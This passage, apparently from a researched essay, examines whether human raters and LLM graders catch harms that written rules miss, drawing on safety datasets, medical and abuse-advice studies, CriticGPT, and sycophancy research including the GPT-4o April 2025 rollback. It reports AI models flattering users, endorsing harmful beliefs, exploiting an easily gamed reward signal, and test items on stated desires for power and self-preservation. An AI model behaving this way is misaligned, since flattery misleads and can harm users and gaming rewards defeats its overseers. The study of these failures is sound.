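The researchers picked five such traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, and wrote four principles against each. An LLM grader used these principles to compare pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. They trained a second reward model on choices made under general guidance, roughly "do what's best for humanity", which named none of the traits. They then tested both models on multiple-choice questions in which only one of the two answers expressed a troubling trait.

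The general principle discouraged the traits nearly as well as the specific ones did. The reward model trained with it also detected conventional harms better than one trained on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers judged an assistant trained with the general principle to be almost as harmless as one trained with principles that targeted those harms. Only the largest models generalised this well from such a short instruction, and specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

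This is some of the better evidence that an open question can reach harms nobody has named. Human comparisons did significantly worse on these traits than the trait-specific principles, even when they included comparisons about harm. But the test questions were not subtle. In one, the model had to say whether it should shape politics and the economy to serve its own goals, and the harmless answer was "no". An LLM grader might do much worse with harm hidden in a long, useful answer. The grader was also asked what was best for humanity, which is much closer to asking about harm than to asking which answer a user would prefer.

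Kundu and colleagues acknowledged that a short principle leaves important moral questions to a model whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes up the same concern, arguing that a model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, which may favour some perspectives over others, and that developers may struggle to detect the bias before they release the assistant. A single grader may miss the same harm in every conversation, whereas a group of raters at least has different blind spots.

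Specific principles have been tested less than their apparent precision suggests. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate such principles, notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a trained model follows any particular one.

### What annotators put under "Other"

In some safety datasets, annotators first look for a fitting category in a list of harms, and if there is none, they can choose "Other" and describe the harm in their own words. This is closer than Sparrow's experiment to how a backstop would work, because the same person checks the list and reports harms outside it.

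*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes one such dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, built to train models that screen conversations for unsafe content. At least three of the twelve annotators labelled each example. The list of labels had 12 named categories of harm, plus "Other" and "Needs Caution", which was for ambiguous cases.

In the published counts, 132 examples fall under "Other" and 12,455 under the named categories, so "Other" makes up about 1% of the examples marked as harmful. Each example seems to have a single label in these counts, so they could leave out harms that only one annotator described as "Other".

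Much of the difference from Sparrow is probably due to the longer list of harms in *AEGIS*, since a longer list leaves fewer harms for an open question to turn up. The categories in *AEGIS* include violence, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. These would cover at least nine of the 20 unlisted harms in Sparrow's conversations, namely the advice on killing, suicide and crime.

But the figure could also be as low as 1% because annotators overlooked unlisted harms or filed them elsewhere. They used "Needs Caution" for 3,461 examples, 26 times as many as "Other". Annotators who felt uneasy about an example but couldn't name the problem could easily choose "Needs Caution" instead of inventing a category, and an unfamiliar harm might leave them unsure in this way. Nobody has reported how many of the 3,461 examples contained a harm missing from the list.

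The follow-up, by Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, reports that the "Other" option led to nine further categories:

- illegal activity
- immoral or unethical content
- unauthorised advice
- politics, misinformation and conspiracy
- fraud and deception
- copyright and plagiarism
- high-risk government decision-making
- malware
- manipulation

The researchers call these categories sparse, but some still look useful. Manipulation, for example, can be polite, so a list built around violence, sex and abuse could easily omit it. However, "Immoral or unethical" is hardly more specific than "Other".

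It is also unclear how many of the nine the annotators discovered for themselves. They could write a free description or choose from a set of possible categories that the researchers had not yet added to the main list, so an annotator could choose "malware", for example, without having thought of it. The instructions also linked to examples. Eight of the nine had already appeared in much the same form in the 2024 paper, which describes what seems to be the same annotation work.

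The annotators had other help that a preference rater lacks. They were told to consider whether a text made them uncomfortable, which invited them to use the kind of gut feeling that the Flemish doctors recorded. They were looking for harm throughout, and the material included many deliberately provocative requests. They also labelled whole conversations, so an "Other" might refer to the user's request rather than the assistant's answer.

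Ghosh and colleagues then tested whether naming the nine categories improved a screening model. They used the same training examples and the same safe and unsafe labels, and changed only whether the model was given the extra category names. With the names, the model's average F1 score on four outside tests rose from 0.787 to 0.803. F1 combines the share of harms caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The advantage disappeared once the training data also included examples of assistants refusing harmful requests, when the model scored 0.808 with the extra names and 0.813 without them.

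## Can raters see harms that take expertise or context to recognise?

Raters can report only the harms they notice. Much of what Sparrow's raters found outside the rules, such as advice on killing people, would alarm any reader, but other harmful answers look like good ones. A rater may not know the fact about the user that makes an answer dangerous, or may lack the expertise to see what is wrong with it. She may also be able to find the problem, but not in the time the task allows. A written rule helps much more with some of these difficulties than with others.

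### What the rater doesn't know about the user

In an OpenAI experiment described by Mu and colleagues, annotators ranked replies to requests about self-harm. Some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped a user in another country.

Recognising this harm takes no training. Anyone who wondered where the user lived would see the problem, but a phone number probably made a reply look careful. The preference labels therefore favoured the replies that contained the harm. Mu and colleagues don't say how many annotators made this mistake. They blame vague instructions, which leave annotators to rely on personal biases, and note that fixing such mistakes often means relabelling data or collecting more.

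A written rule would have done better. It could require the assistant to give a crisis line that works where the user lives, or to ask for the user's country if that is unknown. A rater with no clinical training could apply that rule. VERA-MH, a rubric for judging how chatbots handle suicide risk, includes a similar criterion. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians used the rubric to rate 90 conversations. In 41 of their 270 ratings of how well the chatbot guided users to human care, they saw a high potential for harm because it had not given a specific, valid crisis resource that was open at all hours.

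But somebody has to think of the missing fact before writing a rule about it, and many facts about a user can change whether advice is safe. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) tested how much these facts matter in health and personal finance, using answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions that anyone might ask. An LLM grader scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular user whose profile it could read. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles.

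The average score for highly vulnerable users, who might be ill, isolated and in debt, fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The generic score was, if anything, slightly too low for users with few vulnerabilities.

The researchers did not check the grader's scores against a large set of human judgements, and a profile full of hardships may have led it to mark down answers that were fine. The direction of the effect is still plausible. Advice to put all spare money towards a debt may suit someone with savings but leave someone without savings unable to pay for medicine. A human rater who sees only the question and the answer has no more information than the grader had without the profile.

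Kempermann and colleagues tested whether the gap would close if users mentioned the important facts themselves. They added up to five facts about the user to each question, choosing either the facts users said they would be most likely to disclose or the ones professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither choice fully closed the gap.

A rule can partly make up for what the rater doesn't know. For example, she may not know that a user is in debt, but if a rule requires the assistant to ask about debts before it recommends a loan, she can see whether the assistant asked.

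### Medical advice that sounds right

Raters sometimes have to judge answers on subjects they know little about. Contractors rating answers from Google's assistant, Gemini, could once skip questions far outside their expertise, such as a technical one about the heart, but new guidelines told them not to, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Some of Google's raters are specialists. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a Guardian report about "super raters", who include people with doctorates in physics, although most of the first recruits were teachers. Google told the newspaper that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models.

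In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied how lay people judge inaccurate medical advice. The journal NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer the public and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four doctors checked the model's answers for accuracy. The researchers then selected 30 accurate and 30 inaccurate answers from the model, and 30 from doctors.

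In the experiment closest to a rater's task, 96 participants each judged ten answers without knowing who had written them. They rated as valid 95% of the accurate AI answers, 87% of the inaccurate AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers.

Lay people rated 13% of the inaccurate AI answers and about 5% of the accurate ones "not valid". As an alarm for inaccuracy, that rating has a likelihood ratio of 2.6, compared with 25.5 for the Flemish doctors' gut feelings about sick children. Participants rejected answers written by doctors more often than the model's inaccurate ones, perhaps because they found the doctors' answers harder to understand.

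These figures may understate how well lay people judge answers. An answer counted as inaccurate if three of the four doctors said it was only "maybe" accurate, and those doctors knew a model had written it. When six other doctors judged the answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the model's answers and the doctors'. Inaccurate advice also isn't always harmful.

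Harmful answers are also a minority, which makes them harder to pick out. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged 888 answers from four chatbots and found between 5% and 13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot. If 100 of 1,000 answers were unsafe, and lay people were as good at spotting them as Shekar's participants were at spotting inaccurate answers, they would catch 13 and raise 45 false alarms. The residual catch rate could be even lower, because this example still includes the obvious cases that rules would remove.

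More recent models have not clearly made the task easier. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate 90 answers to medical questions from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the three models, including on potential harm, while the lay people rated all three favourably and about equally. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand, by the lay people's own ratings.

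The study was very small, and the lay people rated only whether answers were trustworthy, easy to understand and easy to act on. Shekar and colleagues did not ask their participants about harm either, so neither study shows how many harms lay people would find if asked to look. But preference raters often aren't asked to look for harms, so these results may be a fair guide to what they overlook.

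Lay people sometimes notice weak answers. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients rated replies by physicians and a chatbot to messages from people with cancer. For messages about medical decisions, the panel gave the chatbot one of the two lowest trustworthiness ratings 49% of the time, compared with 7% for the physicians. For messages about patient education, trust in the two did not differ significantly.

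*Human vs. artificial intelligence* offers more support for the backstop argument. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared answers by physicians and ChatGPT to 70 questions about drug treatment. Each preferred the physicians' answers in at least 97% of cases, and their agreement was very high (Krippendorff's alpha 0.94). They agreed much less on which answers contained factual errors (alpha 0.49). People can evidently agree on which answer is better even when they disagree about what is wrong with the other.

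However, the physicians' answers won so consistently that any of several cues might have identified them. Both the beginner and the expert also thought these answers were better written. But a preference rater usually compares two answers from the same assistant, and the dangerous one may be just as well written as the other.

A rule that medical advice must be accurate would not help a lay rater, because she would need medical knowledge to apply it. A specialist could write narrower rules that a lay rater could check in seconds, for example that the assistant must ask about blood thinners before recommending certain painkillers. But patients ask about every part of medicine, and each rule would cover only a few questions.

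### Warnings that should have been there

An answer can be dangerous because of what it leaves out, even if everything in it is reasonable. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot advice for people whose partners use phones, shared accounts or trackers to watch or harass them. They put questions from online forums and the research literature to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for survivors of partner violence. Experts rated between 54% and 74% of each chatbot's answers unsafe.

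The most common safety problems were missing warnings. The experts recorded 88 cases in which an answer should have included advice to avoid alerting the abuser, and 80 in which it should have included a warning that making changes could lead to escalation. Someone who works with survivors knows that an abusive partner may notice and react if a survivor changes all her passwords, but most people would think changing them was sensible advice.

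The researchers also asked 114 survivors how confident they would feel about following the advice and how difficult it would be. Their ratings did not distinguish answers that experts considered perfect from flawed ones. But some survivors raised safety concerns in their comments, especially that the answers did not account for escalation. These survivors had knowledge that most raters lack, and they described a danger that the ratings could not record.

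Written rules look especially useful here because the same mistakes recurred. Prakash and colleagues identified 45 kinds of mistake and found that chatbots from different developers made the same ones. Two researchers rated the answers using a written rubric and agreed well about which were unsafe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

One of the most common omissions is failing to warn the user that the abuser may notice the change. A specialist could write a rule that has raters check for this warning, and most lay raters could do so without knowing anything about abuse. But the rule would not help with an omission that no specialist had yet come across.

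### Answers that raters called flawless

The abuse experts checked about three authoritative sources for each question. Few people comparing answers quickly could do the same, although research on computer code suggests that more time alone would not solve the problem.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to point out errors in code. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded a description of each, so the researchers could measure how many CriticGPT caught. DeepMind's test of open questions had no such set of known faults.

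CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who worked on ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' Python experience, spent a median of 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and look things up. McAleese and colleagues attributed the reviewers' poorer results mainly to shorter reviews, followed by gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

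The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

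The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the "flawless" answers, the problems it found would affect 6% of the total, the same share that a second reader found without help. If it flagged half, they would affect 12%. CriticGPT also invented problems more often than people did, and some contractors may have believed it. Even so, the experiment shows that answers labelled "flawless" could contain serious errors, though the researchers did not separate harmful errors from merely unhelpful ones.

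McAleese and colleagues also found that contractors agreed more about the quality of critiques when they had a description of the bug. A rule that describes what to look for can help raters in the same way. But a developer couldn't have written a rule for most of these bugs in advance, because each was specific to its code.

CriticGPT is now an old model. A later paper, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), found that a language model's suggestions swayed crowdworkers' labels on a subjective task, so a model's help may partly replace the human judgement it is meant to support.

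Researchers have also had language models apply specialists' criteria. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, an LLM grader used the same rubric as the clinicians. Of its ratings on whether the chatbot confirmed if the user was suicidal or unsafe, 50% recorded a dangerous failure, close to the clinicians' 53%. But similar percentages can hide disagreement about individual conversations. Across the whole rubric, the most common disagreement, about a fifth of the total, was that the grader gave a rating of high potential for harm where a clinician gave one of best practice.

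### When specialists disagree

Most of these comparisons treat specialists' judgements as correct, but specialists don't always agree on what is harmful. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models in Clinical Infectious Disease Consultations*, specialists and trainee doctors rated the medical harmfulness of some chatbot answers differently.

In mental health, experts and lay people can judge the same reply quite differently. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts' and crowdworkers' judgements of replies to people seeking emotional support. In 48% of the conversations where the experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. This suggests that a single rater could easily mistake a dismissive reply for a kind one. It doesn't show that most crowdworkers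 made that mistake in those conversations, because one was enough for a conversation to count.

Therapists' ratings may not capture all their reservations either. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and general users both rated language models' answers higher than human therapists' answers. Yet the therapists were reluctant to recommend the models for anything beyond general information. They may have had concerns about relying on a chatbot for care, which they could not express by rating individual answers.

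*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mental-health experts disagreed about the safety of AI answers because they held different clinical philosophies, and argues that averaging their scores cannot resolve the disagreement. Writing a rule wouldn't resolve it either. If one clinician writes the rule, lay raters who apply it may agree closely with one another, but other clinicians may still think the rule permits harm.

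## What happens when the harmful answer is the more pleasing one?

A rater may see a danger in an answer and still choose that answer because she likes it better. Sycophancy is the hardest case, because the quality that makes the answer appealing also makes it harmful. A sycophantic assistant tells users what pleases them even when it is untrue or against their interests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

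On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of extravagant flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a case in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers on several reward signals, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which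 had been holding sycophancy in check". The thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A small change in the weights of the reward signals can lead training to favor flattery. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 2 on the main signal and 0 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 1 and 3. If the thumbs signal counts for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 1.6 to 1.4. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher by the same margin, and training makes flattery more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that the thumbs signal was easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning tends to raise whichever reward is easiest to raise.

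Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their usage. These users seemed to like the model. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI's own experts also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

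OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and launched the model. By Sunday 27 April, it saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. It later said that the launch had been "the wrong call".

### Uneasy experts and contented users

The testers' unease is a good example of an expert's free impression working as a backstop. It pointed towards a harm that no evaluation in OpenAI's launch process tracked, and OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention to the testers' concerns.

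But the warning was weak, because no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's account also omits how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a false-alarm rate for them, as the Flemish researchers could for doctors' gut feelings. Lambert notes that odd-seeming models are common in development and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. If testers had misgivings about half of all updates, OpenAI could learn little from their misgivings about this one.

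The testers also had an advantage over ordinary raters because they spent a long time with the model. One flattering reply can pass for kindness, and the problem may become obvious only after several. A rater who compares two answers to a single request may never see the pattern.

Users' judgements failed as a safeguard in both places where OpenAI relied on them. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped make the model sycophantic during training, and their approval in the A/B tests then counted in its favour.

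Users may still have judged most of their conversations correctly. Lambert raises the possibility that the new model was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. In that case, a good average over all conversations would hide the harm in a few of them.

Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the request and judges the answer, especially if that person is the user. A user who asks whether he was right to stop taking his medication may hope for a yes, and a thumbs-up button lets him rate the answer himself.

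### A rule that nobody measured

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". The gap was therefore in measurement, not in the rules as it was with Sparrow and doxing. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had released public tests for sycophancy about a year and a half earlier, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*.

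The episode is weaker evidence for the backstop argument than it first appears, because the testers' impressions partly made up for a missing measurement rather than a missing rule. A rule-based label for whether each answer flattered the user might have caught the problem, and would have identified it as flattery.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, try some updates on volunteers first, and tell users about even subtle changes.

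OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better guide than a thumbs-up, since some users will come to regret bad advice. But a user may stay satisfied if the assistant has persuaded him that he was right all along.

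At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law reported that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. So outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept its promises. Only three months had passed since the rollback, though, and OpenAI may have done work that it had not described in detail.

### Agreeing with a false belief

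Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had already investigated whether human preferences reward sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a formula to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

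For each feature, φ is 1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight α measures how much the feature helps an answer get chosen. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out test data, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of a win, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, for instance from 50% to 56%, which is a weight of about 0.24. But the weights are added together, so an answer with four advantages of that size and no disadvantages would win about 72% of the time. A harmful answer can therefore beat a safer one even if no single feature strongly favors it.

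The researchers next collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that agreed with the user. To make each sycophantic reply as persuasive as they could, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

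The reward model Anthropic used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers without internet access mostly preferred explained corrections to sycophantic replies, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not just stated the misconceptions themselves and probably did not hold them, so they had less reason than the imagined user to resent being corrected.

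These results are partly encouraging. People often mark down a pleasing falsehood if they can see it is false and the alternative answer explains why. A reward model trained partly on human preferences can also help. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic, the chosen answers became more truthful.

For the hardest misconceptions, though, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. A grader that always favoured the truth would have cut this to about 25%. So a truthful answer was available for roughly three-quarters of these misconceptions, but the reward model selected one in only about a third of those cases. Claude 2 is now several generations old, so the exact rates matter less than the drop in performance on the harder cases.

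### Answers that sound sure of themselves

A confident tone can please a rater even when the answer contains no flattery. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers give answers an overall score from 1 to 5 and another group mark ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Under 1% of the answers contained harmful content, too few to show how much it would have affected the score.

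The researchers then had models answer in either an assertive or a cautious, uncertain tone, and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers than in answers written in the models' normal tone, but the crowdworkers found more.

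Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean they rose in perfect step. Raters may reward confidence, or better answers may tend to sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence because it shows that crowdworkers missed errors.

Rule-based labels were affected too, since the crowdworkers who missed these errors had been asked specifically whether the response was factually incorrect. In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer written for a different request. The answer was irrelevant but no less accurate, yet crowdworkers marked it down for accuracy too. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first, which then influences how they judge each kind of error. They think that precise instructions, examples and trained annotators would reduce the problem but not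 remove it.

### Advice that takes the user's side

People can look up a misconception or a factual error, but personal advice often has no answer to check against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

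The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. In about half of these conversations, the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, had instructions to endorse what the user had done, and in the rest it had instructions to disapprove.

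Participants who received endorsement rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read criticism.

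Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted their source more and were more inclined to use it again. The endorsement had much the same effect on how people judged the dispute whether the reply's style was friendly or neutral, and whether they believed it came from a person or an AI system.

This is a serious problem for any safeguard that relies on the user. The guide to the colleague's address harms someone else. Here the user may be harmed too, but part of the harm is that he becomes surer of himself, which gives him even less reason to mark the answer down. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants described the endorsing and disapproving chatbots as objective about equally often.

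The comparison was stark, however. According to the preprint, the disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have given it lower ratings because it scolded them, and might have liked a tactful reply that agreed with them on only some points. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

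It is also hard to know how many participants with real conflicts were in the wrong, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous disputes and nobody heard the other side. For the imagined disputes, the Reddit community had at least judged who was wrong. Finally, each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the results apply more directly to a single rating, such as a thumbs-up, than to a choice between two answers.

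### When raters mark flattery down

Agreement isn't always sycophantic, since users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. An LLM grader first judged whether the user's claim was valid and then how far each answer agreed with it. The grader's verdicts matched those of a majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

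The researchers applied this method to three sets of human preferences. Their main measure was the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. A positive margin means that raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often.

| Preference data | Who chose the answers | Margin for all claims | Margin for invalid moral claims |
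|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. In the remaining pairs, raters picked the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the Arena and Anthropic data and 52% in Community Alignment. This preference was weak overall, but in the Arena and Anthropic data it was often strong where the user's claim was valid and agreement was appropriate.

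The exception is Arena's margin of 23.4 points for invalid claims about morals and relationships, the kind of claim a user in a dispute might make. Arena's margin also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims, while the margin in Anthropic's data fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

Community Alignment shows that human raters can penalise unwarranted agreement. The margin was −2.3 points for invalid moral claims and −7.7 points for unsupported claims about users themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's annotators may have judged answers with values in mind, while Arena's users voted for the answers they liked.

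This fits Schulman's suspicion that sycophancy arises when people judge answers to their own questions, but doesn't confirm it, because Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged answers to their own requests and only slightly favored agreement with invalid moral claims. They were paid, though, and may have cared less than Arena's users about being told they were right. The three sets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, any of which could explain the results.

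*ELEPHANT* (2025) found a similar mixture in 1,404 requests for personal advice from other preference datasets. Preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than rejected ones. But they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation, which is often the harmful part. If a user asks how to make his sister apologise, an answer can be sympathetic and still question whether she is the one who should apologise.

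*FIGS* (2026) criticises *ELEPHANT*'s measures for counting warmth as a sign of sycophancy. In *FIGS*'s test, cold replies passed *ELEPHANT*'s scorers, but most failed a separate check on whether they acknowledged users' feelings appropriately. If the criticism is right, some of the apparent preference for sycophancy is a preference for kindness, which is not a mistake by raters.

Written criteria can also reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an LLM grader turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into scoring rubrics, then trained a small model on its scores. Training with rubrics that emphasised these values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training with rubrics that played them down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, and values picked at random moved the results in both directions. Still,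 a developer who writes "be supportive" may get more flattery than one who lets raters use their own judgement.

### Preferences may not be the main cause

Many researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this by following three openly documented models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through each stage of training. They measured sycophancy in three ways: whether the model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, echoed the user's opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice.

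Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. After the previous stage, in which models learn from examples of good answers, each model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four, and left one unchanged. Across all nine, the average increase was about 0.3 points.

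Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of activity in the models associated with sycophancy, and measured how strongly each set of training data produced it. The four sets that produced it most strongly all came from the stage before preference training. The researchers caution that this does not prove those data caused the sycophancy.

The findings weaken the claim that human preferences make assistants sycophantic, at least in these models. They may not apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Developers of open models often use a language model instead of people to choose the preferred answers, so the results may also reveal little about human raters.

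However, if preference training reliably caught sycophancy, it should have lowered the scores substantially in most of the comparisons, not just avoided raising them. The three models still echoed users' opinions in 82% to 92% of the tests afterward. Sharma and colleagues had made the same point about Claude 2. Its sycophancy may have begun earlier in training, but a reward model that strongly penalised it should have trained it out, and they did not see that happen.

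## How do raters judge cases they have never met?

A rater may have no settled view of a harm that is new to her, but she still has to judge it. This matters if holistic labels are meant to be a backstop for rules, because the harms that rules miss are often ones that nobody foresaw, and raters have had no more practice judging them than the rule-writers had.

### Answers from people without an opinion

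In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many RLHF labels may not record genuine preferences. They draw on two older ideas about how people answer questions.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to several political questions correlated little with their answers to the same questions at another time. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. People may give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and results can change dramatically when a survey adds "I don't know" as an option. Preference tasks often lack that option. Bai and colleagues' raters, for example, could not even declare a tie.

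A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out this idea in 1995. It helps explain why people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. People may also choose option A over option B and then give B the higher score. A holistic preference label and an overall harm rating from the same rater could therefore rank the same two answers differently.

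Raters may judge an unfamiliar case arbitrarily or be swayed by a passing impression. Suppose a grieving user asks an assistant to write to him as his dead mother. One answer does so, and the other suggests that he write her a letter. A rater who has never considered whether an assistant should imitate the dead might pick either answer for no reason. Or she might choose the imitation because its warmth moves her, but prefer the other answer on another day, after reading about lonely people and chatbots. Haidt's students, who heard a story about incest between a brother and sister, at least had a familiar taboo to react to.

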